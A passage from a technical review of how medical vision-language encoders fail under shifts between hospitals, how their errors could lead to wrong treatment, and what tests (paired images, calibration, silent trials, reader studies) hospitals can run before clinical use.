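But average accuracy on the familiar patients was only about 61% for questions with fixed options. If these were all balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that fell to guessing would still have a relative robustness of 50/61, or 82%. Fine-tuned models did only about 11% better than versions trained without the images, and a model that makes little use of the X-ray would lose little accuracy when the patient changes. Kahl and colleagues question whether the result would hold for a more accurate model.

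### Shift inside the encoder

Several experiments have examined how the encoder itself affects performance under shift. *Beyond Accuracy*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares encoders and ways of merging image and question features on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD. It reports that the choice of encoder alone changed calibration by up to 12% and the loss of accuracy under perturbation by up to 25%. These are maxima, so most choices of encoder would matter less. The researchers also altered the inputs, which is not the same as collecting scans from another hospital.

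Accuracy fell most when perturbations involved both the image and the text. Performance tended to fall more the further a perturbation moved the merged features, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This shift can be measured without correct answers, which makes it attractive for monitoring, but measuring it requires an unaltered version of the same input, which a hospital with a new scanner would not normally have.

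Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, used four real collections of chest X-rays. They first trained image classifiers on ChestXray14 and tested them on CheXpert. With a frozen encoder, AUC was 0.82 after pretraining on everyday photographs and 0.87 after pretraining on unlabelled chest X-rays. With partial fine-tuning, the figures were 0.85 and 0.88. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

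They then trained contrastive encoders on X-rays and text from PadChest and tested whether the encoders could match images from another collection, OpenI, to their exact text. The better encoder ranked the right text first among 6,800 candidates for about four images, compared with one expected from guessing. It ranked the right text in the top ten for about 14 images, compared with ten expected from guessing.

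The encoders also did badly without a change of hospital. On PadChest, with 15,000 candidates, the best of them ranked the right text first for only about 23 images. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much the change of hospital mattered. Many of the candidate texts were identical or equivalent, so some recorded misses may have been texts that also fit the image. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the scores as clinical retrieval accuracy.

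Their linear probes on the frozen embeddings could predict which folder of OpenI an image came from. OpenI doesn't record hospitals, so the folders are only a proxy for an image's source. If an encoder separates images by source, a classifier built on it can learn that patients from one source are usually ill, and this rule fails at a hospital where most patients aren't.

Removing the source information also made the model less useful. Standardising each image's features separately within the network did most to stop the probe from identifying the source, but it also reduced the model's usefulness the most. Adversarial training had a moderate effect on both. When the researchers used adversarial training to adapt a classifier to unlabelled CheXpert images, its AUC rose at first and then fell as they made the training stronger. Some of the information that distinguishes hospitals is evidently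 also useful for diagnosis, perhaps because hospitals treat different diseases.

### Confidence at a new hospital

A doctor can more easily work around a model's errors if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Developers usually correct calibration after training, for instance by dividing the model's scores by a temperature chosen on held-out cases. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that most research has tested such corrections on a single dataset, so it is unclear whether they still work on other datasets.

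*MVC-Bench* (2026) tested whether the calibration methods that work best on familiar data also work best on outside data. It ranked seven methods on both kinds of data for each of eight models, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pathology images. If the rankings carried over, the correlation between the two would be close to 1. For most models on retinal images, it was near zero or negative, so the best method at one hospital was often a poor choice at the next. A hospital that adopts a model would have to check the model's calibration on local cases.

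*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) examines models that return only a verdict, without the confidence score that standard calibration methods need. The verdict also depends on the prompt and on the software that extracts it from the model's reply. The audit holds out whole institutions to test whether agreement with the reference labels at known hospitals can predict agreement at a new one.

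### Words printed on the scan

Hospitals also differ in what they print on their images. In *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* (January 2026), Takeda and Sakai compared medical and general encoders on eight types of medical image. One collection had 780 breast ultrasound images, some with words or lines added by staff. Every encoder grouped these images partly by the additions. The groups followed the meaning of anatomical words such as "Breast" and "Axilla" (armpit) more than words such as "Left" and "Right".

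The researchers then trained a linear classifier to sort the images by diagnosis. They covered random parts of each image and measured the effect on the classifier's output to find out which regions mattered. In their examples, the classifier relied on the printed words. Those words could improve its score if, for instance, staff scan the armpit more often when they suspect that a cancer has spread. The classifier would lose this advantage at a hospital that prints different words or none.

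Takeda and Sakai are inconsistent about which encoders printed text affects most. In the abstract they write that general encoders are particularly vulnerable, but in the results they report no significant difference between medical and general encoders, and in the conclusion they describe both as highly susceptible. The detailed results are more reliable, so a hospital should not expect a medical encoder to ignore printed text. Takeda and Sakai did not measure how far accuracy falls when the words are removed, so the size of the problem is unknown. Someone could also deliberately alter an image to exploit this kind of sensitivity.

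Performance may also depend on the file format. Scanners often record 4,096 or more shades of grey, while the standard software for these encoders expects ordinary images with 256. Takeda and Sakai note that the conversion probably has a substantial effect on the embeddings, and that it is largely untested how well existing models work on different formats. Two hospitals using the same encoder could therefore get different embeddings from the same scan if they convert it differently.

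## How could an encoder's error lead to the wrong treatment?

An encoder's error harms a patient only if it changes what someone does. A clinician may act on a wrong answer about a scan. A system may retrieve the wrong cases or guidelines and base its advice on them. A model that uses the encoder's embedding may wrongly predict that a patient will respond to a drug.

### Acting on a wrong answer

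Suppose a hospital asks a Med-VQA system whether each of 1,000 patients has a pleural effusion, and doctors treat every patient for whom the answer is "yes". Of these patients, 100 have an effusion. The table compares two systems that both answer "no" for 90% of the patients without one.

| Outcome | 90% sensitivity | 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and treated | 90 | 70 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 30 |
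| Healthy and treated needlessly | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy and left alone | 810 | 810 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 88% |

The second system misses three times as many ill patients as the first, but its accuracy is only two points lower. An encoder could cause the additional misses by giving small effusions nearly the same embedding as clear lungs. Even the first system treats as many healthy patients as ill ones, because healthy patients outnumber ill ones nine to one.

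Few doctors would drain fluid from a chest because of a single answer. They usually guide the needle with ultrasound, which would show if there was no fluid, so a wrong "yes" often leads only to an unnecessary test. A wrong "no" is harder to catch, because doctors rarely order an ultrasound for a patient who seems to have no fluid. The patient may come back sicker or recover anyway, and nobody has to look at the first X-ray again in either case.

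A hospital that checks only the positive answers will find the 90 false alarms but none of the missed patients. To find the missed patients, someone has to reread some of the X-rays that the system cleared. With the less sensitive system, 30 of the 840 cleared patients are ill, so a random sample of 100 cleared patients would include three or four who are ill, on average.

The question also affects how easily a clinician can catch a mistake. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* points out that specialists can review the output of well-defined tasks such as finding tumour regions or counting dividing cells. A doctor who does not simply defer to the system can look for an effusion in the same way. An answer to "What treatment does this patient need?" is harder to check, because it combines a reading of the image with a diagnosis and a choice of therapy.

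### The treatment threshold

Whether 90 useful treatments justify 90 needless ones depends on the treatment. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the standard rule in 1975. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, *H* the harm of treating one who does not, and *p* the probability of disease. Treatment does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

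$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If an antibiotic helps an ill patient four times as much as it harms a healthy one, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. For an operation that harms a healthy patient twice as much as it helps an ill one, it is 2/3, or 67%. Half of the patients the more sensitive system flags are ill, so a "yes" from it justifies the antibiotic but not the operation.

The rule works only with the true probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of disease, but only 15% of patients with that score are ill. With *H* = 1 and *B* = 4, the doctor expects an average gain of 0.30 × 4 − 0.70 × 1 = 0.50 and prescribes the antibiotic. The actual average gain is 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25, so miscalibration has reversed the decision. If the model overstated every patient's risk in this way, it would still rank the patients in the same order, so a developer who looked only at AUC would not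 notice the error.

A zero-shot score can reverse a decision even more easily, because it isn't a probability of disease. If a surgeon treated it as one, the X-ray in the earlier example would justify the operation with the model's temperature set to 0.01, which gave a score of 0.88, but not with it set to 0.07, which gave 0.57.

A change in how common the disease is can have the same effect. In the earlier comparison of a ward with a screening programme, a 20% treatment threshold would justify treating flagged patients on the ward, where 79% of them are ill, but not in the programme, where 8% are.

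### Advice from the wrong patient's report

Some systems find the stored cases most similar to a new scan and give their reports to a language model. A wrong match can then put one patient's findings into another patient's report. *M3Retrieve* (2025), a benchmark for medical retrieval, notes that viral rashes and drug rashes can look alike. A doctor who suspects a drug rash will usually consider stopping the drug, but if the system retrieves advice for a viral rash, the patient could keep taking the drug.

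*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often retrieved text introduces errors. For each of 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, BiomedCLIP selected three reports from a pool of 400 studies of other patients. LLaVA-1.5 then wrote reports with and without them. In a third condition, it received reports that the researchers had chosen to conflict with the patient's findings. The second column shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's reports contained a finding that was in the retrieved text but not in the radiologist's report.

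| Text given to the model | Reports with a false finding from that text | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.201 |
| Three reports selected by BiomedCLIP | 76% | 0.402 |
| Three conflicting reports | 98% | 0.043 |

Retrieval doubled the F1 score for clinical findings but also added a false finding to most reports. A developer who tracked only the F1 score would have seen the improvement and missed the false findings. Of the reports written with retrieval, 76% shared a false finding with the text that BiomedCLIP supplied. Part of this overlap is coincidence, since 18% of the reports written without retrieval also shared a false finding with the text that BiomedCLIP would have supplied.

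Most of the rest was copying from the retrieved reports. When BiomedCLIP selected those reports, 95% of the new reports contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent", which could wrongly imply that a patient had had surgery.

Of the 28 patients with normal X-rays, 24 were matched with at least one abnormal case. Idoko and colleagues think this is because the embeddings mostly reflect anatomy and how the X-ray was taken. However, 72% of the test X-rays were abnormal. If the pool had the same mix, three reports drawn at random would include an abnormal one for about 27 of the 28 patients. BiomedCLIP would then be only slightly better than a random draw on this measure, and adding normal cases to the pool might help as much as a better encoder.

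The best match's average similarity was almost the same whether the new report gained a false finding (0.944) or not (0.941), so the scores didn't help identify these errors. Requiring a minimum similarity can still prevent some obvious mistakes. The system in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) rejected a photograph that wasn't a chest X-ray, because nothing in its archive was similar enough. It still sometimes retrieved cases with similar anatomy but a different clinical picture.

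Idoko and colleagues also simulated a filter that keeps a retrieved report only if its findings overlap enough with the patient's. It removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text without reducing how many of the patient's real findings the text covered. But the filter used the correct labels, which aren't available for a new patient. When the researchers used the findings in LLaVA's own report instead, coverage of the real findings fell from 60% to 16%. They propose using a separate X-ray classifier to identify the patient's findings, but it might mix up the same patients if it used BiomedCLIP as its backbone.

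The study is a small pilot, and LLaVA-1.5 missed most findings with or without retrieval, so a model trained for radiology might copy less. The researchers tested report writing, not treatment advice. But a treatment plan based on a report with such errors would start from the wrong facts.

Searches for written guidance can fail too. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), a system searched for relevant pages and used them to answer medical exam questions. One rater classified its errors:

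| Where the error arose | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| No relevant page among the top 100 | 35.9% |
| A filter dropped a relevant page | 19.7% |
| A rewritten query went off topic | 14.9% |
| The model misinterpreted a relevant page | 29.5% |

About 70% of the errors therefore arose in the search. The questions were not about patients' scans, so the proportions could differ in a clinic.

A clinician could catch many retrieval errors by comparing the retrieved scans with the patient's own. Software could also write the advice with and without retrieval and highlight the differences, or mark phrases copied from other patients' reports. Without such aids, the errors are hard to spot because a real radiologist wrote the copied sentences, and their specific detail makes the report convincing.

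### Why retrieved cases are wrong together

Agreement among several retrieved cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of five cases has a 10% chance of being wrong for the patient, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance that most are wrong is only 0.9%, so a system that followed the majority would rarely be wrong.

But the system finds all five cases with the same patient embedding. If the encoder places an X-ray with a consolidation among X-rays with effusions, all of that X-ray's nearest neighbours will tend to show effusions. Suppose the encoder misplaces 10% of patients so badly that each case retrieved for them has a 64% chance of being wrong. For everyone else the chance is 4%, so the average across all patients is still 10%.

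| How errors occur | At least one of five wrong | At least three of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| Mostly in the 10% of patients whom the encoder misplaces | 27% | 7.5% |
| All five cases right or all five wrong | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that at least one case is wrong, but far more likely that most are. The wrong cases then agree with each other, and a doctor may mistake that agreement for confirmation.

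Pathology images provide evidence of a shared cause. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) classified each tissue image by a vote among its nearest neighbours. When the vote was wrong, they checked which hospital the misleading neighbours came from. With five hospitals, about 20% would come from the same hospital as the classified image by chance. For the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% did among the closest neighbours. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and the encoder had grouped images by those differences.

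Phikon-v2 learned from images alone, but encoders trained with text have the same weakness. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) measured how far each of 20,400 small images was from images with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and from images with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The hospital affected the distance at least as much as the diagnosis did for 22.5% of images with CONCH and 40.3% with MUSK, a newer image–text model. Across 20 pathology encoders, the share ranged from 9% to 99%. It was 34.5% for a version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary pictures, so MUSK's training on pathology did not protect it.

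Developers can reduce the hospital's effect on the embeddings. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), earlier researchers combined standardised stain colours with a correction to the embeddings, but accuracy still fell between hospitals. Additional training may work better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a robustness index rose by 0.048 to 0.366 for every encoder tested and tended towards about 0.9. This index is the share of informative neighbours that match an image's biology instead of its hospital. A retrieval system could also take at most one case from each hospital, so that a single laboratory's staining could not determine the whole vote.

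### Predicting who will respond to a drug

An embedding affects treatment most directly when a model uses it to predict whether a drug will work. A prominent example is MUSK, which Stanford researchers published in *Nature* in January 2025. According to *Translating multimodal foundation models into oncology* (Park and Yoo, 2025), the Stanford team first trained MUSK to fill in hidden parts of pathology images and medical text from separate collections, then trained it contrastively on about one million matching image–text pairs.

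Doctors often decide whether to give immunotherapy for lung cancer by testing the tumour for PD-L1, a protein that can protect cancer cells from the immune system. Conger (2025) writes in *Unique Stanford Medicine-designed AI predicts cancer prognoses, responses to treatment*, an article for Stanford's medical school, that MUSK correctly identified patients who benefited from immunotherapy about 77% of the time, compared with 61% for PD-L1. Conger doesn't name the measure behind these percentages. If it is AUC, the share of patients MUSK classifies correctly would depend on the cut-off.

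Other groups have found that MUSK's performance varies between hospitals. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) includes one set of breast cancer results in which MUSK's mean AUC was 0.918 at the internal hospital and 0.720 at an external one, where ResNet50, an older general-purpose network, reached 0.736. *Development and Validation of a Pathomics Model for Prognosis Prediction* used MUSK to predict survival in breast cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Its C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, was 0.634 at one outside hospital and 0.818 at another. Both papers present rival models, so their researchers had less reason to get the best results out of MUSK.

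*Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ELF, a later model that combines CONCH with four other pathology encoders. Combining encoders could correct errors that only one of them makes. The researchers tested ELF's predictions of treatment response on 1,736 patients in 21 groups, including 1,057 patients who had received immunotherapy.

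For lung cancer, ELF's AUC was 0.732 at Stanford and 0.640 at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where PD-L1 alone reached 0.603. With only 226 New York patients, chance could easily explain ELF's lead over PD-L1. Adding PD-L1 and the number of mutations in the tumour to ELF's score raised the AUC to 0.722.

In New York, the combined model identified 86% of the patients with a durable response and 44% of those without one. The published figures imply that about 37.5% of these patients had a durable response. Scaled up to 1,000 patients, the results would be:

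| Prediction | Durable response | No durable response |
|---|---|---|
| Will respond | 323 | 350 |
| Will not respond | 52 | 275 |

If doctors withheld immunotherapy from everyone in the second row, they would spare 275 patients a drug that would not have given them a durable response, but deny it to 52 who would have had one. Those 52 errors would be almost impossible to discover later, because nobody would know how these patients would have done on the drug. If doctors treated all 1,000 patients and only recorded the predictions, both kinds of error would show up.

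Luo and colleagues chose their cut-off, 0.441, because it gave the smallest *P* value when they compared how long patients above and below it lived without their cancer progressing. This method doesn't weigh the benefit of treatment against its harm. If the score were a true probability of response, a threshold of 0.441 would be right when the benefit was about 1.3 times the harm. A doctor who thought the benefit was ten times the harm would use a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09, which is below the range (0.20 to 0.75) for which Luo and colleagues report a net benefit from the model.

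### Predicting a marker that a laboratory can check

A model can instead predict a tumour feature that doctors already use to choose drugs. ELF also predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that makes some tumours more likely to respond to immunotherapy. Luo and colleagues set a cut-off at which 95% of negative predictions were correct. In their largest outside collection of colorectal cancers, 55% of the tumours that ELF flagged had microsatellite instability.

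A laboratory test can correct the other 45% before anyone prescribes a drug. But Luo and colleagues suggest using ELF to rule patients out and save the cost of testing them. About one in twenty of the patients ruled out would have the feature, and without a laboratory test, nobody would know which ones. Luo and colleagues also mention a safer alternative, testing every tumour but starting with the flagged ones.

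The reliability of such predictions can also differ greatly between cancers. *Genome-scale molecular profiling from routine histopathology with a multimodal pathology foundation model* presents a newer model, Fuji, that predicts whether a tumour has many mutations, another marker used for immunotherapy. Its AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.91 across 11 cancer types, so an average would not show that its predictions are close to chance for some types.

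### A good response does not mean the best treatment

Even a perfect prediction of response would not tell a doctor which treatment to choose. The doctor needs to know how much better a patient with features *x* would do on the drug than on the alternative:

$$\text{benefit}(x)=P(\text{good outcome with the drug}\mid x)-P(\text{good outcome with the alternative}\mid x)$$

All the patients in Luo and colleagues' immunotherapy groups received immunotherapy, so their outcomes can be used to estimate the first probability but not the second.

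Ranking patients by their predicted response to a treatment can reverse the order of how much they benefit from it. Suppose patient A has a 60% chance of a good outcome with immunotherapy and 55% with chemotherapy, while patient B has 30% with immunotherapy and 10% with chemotherapy. A response model correctly ranks A first, but immunotherapy adds 5 percentage points for A and 20 for B. A hospital that gave immunotherapy only to the patients with the highest scores would choose A, who gains less from it.

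In advanced cancer, Luo and colleagues counted at least six months without progression as a durable response, so a slow-growing tumour could meet that definition even if the drug did nothing. An encoder that recognised slow growth would then predict "response" well, and would probably predict a good outcome on other drugs too.

Luo and colleagues' other results do not rule this out. At the New York hospital, ELF separated patients into two groups, with medians of 2.7 and 8.6 months before progression. It separated patients whether they had immunotherapy alone or with chemotherapy. A useful predictor of immunotherapy response might do this, but so might a general measure of how aggressive the cancer is. The researchers adjusted for age, smoking and PD-L1, among other factors, but no adjustment can make up for the lack of results from patients who had a different treatment.

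The same gap affects survival models. In *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction* (2026), the ten leading encoders had C-indices between about 0.64 and 0.70. Even a model with a C-index of 1 would only rank patients correctly by survival under the treatments they had received.

Records of patients on different drugs can help but can also mislead. If doctors give a milder drug to frailer patients, those patients may die sooner because they were frail, making the drug look worse than it is. The best evidence would come from a randomised trial in which the score did not affect who received which drug. Researchers could then check whether one drug's advantage over the other grew with the score. Luo and colleagues call for prospective trials and acknowledge that predictions from tissue images alone may not be enough to guide treatment.

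### Evidence from treatment advice and patients

Direct tests of treatment recommendations from images seem scarce. *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, includes one. A judge, acting as a senior doctor, grades whether the model interpreted the image correctly, reasoned soundly, and suggested safe treatment and follow-up. A score that combines these criteria would not show how often the advice was dangerous. The small test of clinical decisions by Mayer and colleagues was about rare anatomy and did not cover the choice of a drug.

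None of these studies documents patient harm traced to a contrastive encoder, but they were not designed to find it. Idoko and colleagues used archived X-rays, and the patients in the MUSK and ELF studies had already received their treatment, so the models' errors could not affect it. How often such harm happens is therefore unknown, and the lack of documented cases is not evidence that it is rare.

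Harm of this kind would also be hard to trace. An incident report might record that a patient received the wrong drug, but the hospital may not know which encoder the product contains. To link the wrong drug to the encoder, investigators would need the original scan, the model version, any cases the model retrieved, and the answer the doctor received. They would also need to know what the doctor would have done without that answer.

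## What should be tested before clinical use?

Because a hospital may never trace a wrong treatment back to an encoder, it has to look for the encoder's faults before doctors rely on the system. A system can have all the faults described so far and still get a good overall score, so each fault needs its own test.

### The use, the patients and the version

A test result applies to one system used for one purpose. A purpose such as "tells an emergency doctor whether an adult's chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, before a radiologist reads it" is specific enough to determine which patients belong in the test and which mistakes would matter most, whereas "helps with chest X-rays" is too vague to test.

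The hospital also needs a record of the exact encoder, connecting layer, language model, prompt, image conversion and cut-off. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues warn in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (2026) that a system built on someone else's model is vulnerable to unannounced changes. If the encoder changes, the hospital has to repeat every test.

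Excluding certain patients can distort the results. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, give the example of excluding portable X-rays, which removes many of the sickest patients. They also warn that merged public collections can contain the same scan under two identifiers, so a scan from the training data may reappear in the test data.

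The reference answers used to score a model should be checked too, because a radiologist's report can be wrong. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared five vision–language models, including MedGemma, with radiologists in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, using emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. CT can show fluid that is hard to see on an X-ray. But doctors tend to order CT for patients who worry them, so such a test set may contain too few people with mild or no disease.

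Thirunavukarasu and colleagues recommend that researchers write down their measures and planned analysis before they begin. A hospital can also set the highest error rates it would accept at that point, before it has results it might want to defend.

### Eight tests

The tests below start with those that need only archived scans and some checking by radiologists, so a system that fails one of the first four can go back to its developer before anyone collects data on thousands of patients.

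| Test | Measure | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images with opposite answers | Set accuracy | Both images often get the same answer |
| A finding affirmed and denied for the same image | Share of images for which the system judges both statements correctly | The system accepts both "effusion" and "no effusion" |
| Image removed or swapped | Accuracy without the image; share of correct answers that switch when the image does | Accuracy hardly falls, or answers stay the same after a swap |
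| Reworded questions | Share of questions with at least one changed answer | Rewording turns "yes" into "no" |
| Patient groups | False-negative and false-alarm rates in each group, at the cut-off for clinical use | One group's rate exceeds the agreed limit |
| Hospitals that supplied no training data | The same measures at each hospital | One hospital does far worse, even if the average is good |
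| Calibration | Stated risk compared with the share of patients who are ill | Only 15% of patients with a stated risk of 30% are ill |
| Unsuitable images | Share of unsuitable images answered; share of suitable images declined | The system diagnoses a blank image, or declines ordinary scans |

A hospital's own scans are better for the paired test than a public benchmark such as MediConfusion, which may be in a newer model's training data. Pairs drawn at random from patients with opposite answers indicate how common similarity errors are, while pairs that the system's encoder rates as similar show where those errors occur. With 200 pairs and a set accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

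In the negation test, about half of the X-rays should show the finding, so that a system cannot pass by rejecting every statement that contains "no".

Swapping an image for one with the opposite answer is a stronger test than removing it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports both tests on 2,548 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR. A system that interpreted every X-ray correctly would change every answer after the swap. Four systems that did use the image still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. Another system answered "yes" whatever the image showed.

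Another system changed its answers when the X-ray changed, but the changes did not match the correct labels. A test that only counts changed answers would therefore score this system as using the image. Tests need to measure the share of initially correct answers that change to the correct answer for the new image.

The same study included a medical model that received only the text of the questions. It was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the systems that had the X-rays. On questions that needed the image, the best system beat this text-only model by only 10.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases.

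The rewording test should also change the order of the answer options. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) tested five models on seven radiology tasks and found that each generative model favoured certain options. A hospital should read the rewording result together with the image-swap result, because a system that ignores the image can still give the same answer to every rewording.

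### How many patients are enough?

Only ill patients count towards a false-negative rate. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about *n* of them:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.10\times 0.90}{0.03^2}\approx 384$$

For a rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the hospital needs 384 patients who have the disease. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital has to test about 7,700 to find that many.

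The hospital needs that many ill patients from every group whose rate it wants to measure. If a group makes up 5% of patients, as Black patients do in CheXpert, and the hospital tests everyone who comes in, it needs about 154,000 patients in total. Comparing groups takes even more ill patients: a study needs about 680 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%.

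Developers can reduce the work by searching archives for ill patients from small groups. This is a sound way to measure false negatives if the search doesn't favour obvious cases. But it makes the disease artificially common in the test set, so the hospital cannot use the set directly to measure calibration or the share of flagged patients who are ill.

Ruling out rare dangerous errors takes a large number of test cases. A system that makes no dangerous errors in 300 cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%, because a system with that rate would make no errors in 300 cases about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, *n* cases without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

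The same reasoning applies to hospitals. If a system works at all three randomly chosen hospitals where it is tested, it could still fail at as many as 63% of all hospitals, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. After ten successes out of ten, the limit is 26%. Testing more patients at the same three hospitals does not lower the 63% limit. Success at one hospital is weak evidence of success at the next, because even the way staff position patients can affect a model's performance on X-rays from other hospitals, as de Almeida and colleagues note.

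### Calibration and refusal

A calibration test sorts patients into bands by the risk that the model states, then compares each band's average stated risk with the share of its patients who are ill. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{stated risk}_b-\text{observed risk}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of patients in band *b*, and *N* is the total. A low value can hide errors that cancel out within a band. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for 100 men and 100 women, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women are ill. Then 40 of the 200 patients, or 20%, are ill, so the error for this band is zero. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, the men go untreated although their real risk is 30%.

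The risk bands near the treatment threshold matter most, and each needs enough patients to be checked separately. Checking a stated risk of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 patients in that band.

If a new hospital differs only in how common the disease is, there is a simple correction. The hospital multiplies the odds that the model states by the ratio of the new disease odds to the old ones. Say a model is well calibrated on a ward where 30% of patients have an effusion, and it gives someone in a screening programme a risk of 50%, which is odds of 1. If 1% of people in the programme have an effusion, the corrected odds are

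$$1\times\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.30/0.70}\approx 0.024$$

and the risk is about 2.3%. The correction is wrong if the scanners or the severity of the disease have also changed, so the hospital still has to check it on local patients. Erickson and Salehi concluded that the models' probabilities need local calibration before anyone bases decisions on them, and that rare findings need cut-offs of their own.

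In the refusal test, the hospital gives the system images it should not interpret, such as blank files, the wrong body part or a scan that doesn't match the question. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds images severely distorted by metal implants and images of diseased anatomy unlike anything in the training data.

A system could pass by declining everything, so the hospital also has to count refusals of good scans. *An Exploratory Study* tested four public chatbots on 16 urological images in May 2025. Gemini declined all 16, and Copilot declined four. The researchers attribute this to the platforms' content rules, so the refusals don't show that the models recognised difficult images.

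Asking the same question repeatedly can help decide when a system should decline. Discrete semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers with meaning *k*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, a split of eight to two gives 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. Software can withhold any answer with an entropy above a chosen limit. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applies this filter to radiology, partly because it works on proprietary models whose internal probabilities are hidden. But a system that answers "yes" to every question has an entropy of 0, so the filter would keep all its answers. The filter is therefore useful only for a system that has already passed the swap test.

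### Testing the encoder and the whole system

A system can fail even if its encoder does well when tested alone, because later stages may lose or fail to use what the encoder detects. For example, MedGemma did worse on skin images than its encoder, MedSigLIP.

If a hospital tests only the finished system, the language model's guesses may hide a fault in the encoder. The fault may then go unnoticed until an unusual patient arrives, or until a developer reuses the encoder in a search tool that has no language model.

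A test of the whole system also doesn't show which part needs repair. Suppose the system detects 68% of small effusions. If a linear probe on the encoder's features, trained with plenty of labelled X-rays, detects only 70%, the encoder is the likely problem. If the probe detects 92%, the fault is in a later part of the system.

### Silent running

After the tests on archived scans, a hospital can run a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing on current patients in the intended setting without affecting their care. The system processes scans as they arrive, but no clinician receives its output. The trial exposes the system to the hospital's real mix of patients, scanners and missing records.

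The largest published silent test of a system that writes reports from X-rays took place at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) ran an alert for unexpected pneumothorax silently on 97,651 X-rays between February and April 2024. Software searched the model's draft reports for urgent cases and flagged them about 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists took 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team.

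The system flagged 78 X-rays, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax. Only 33 of the almost 100,000 X-rays in the collection met the criteria for an urgent alert, and the system found 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few urgent cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 56% to 85%. Huang and colleagues used radiologists' final reports as the reference, so a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the system missed would not count as an error.

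The silent run also exposed a fault that a test on archived images would probably have missed. The software flagged six patients who did not meet the alert criteria, because their location and earlier scan results reached the electronic record too late to rule them out.

Hospitals have also run silent trials of simpler tools. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that began with one and used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials differ widely and lack formal guidance. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

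### Reader studies

In a reader study, doctors interpret archived scans with and without the system, which measures its effect on them without endangering patients. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a reader study with five radiologists and 758 chest X-rays. Draft reports cut the average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and the quality scores rose.

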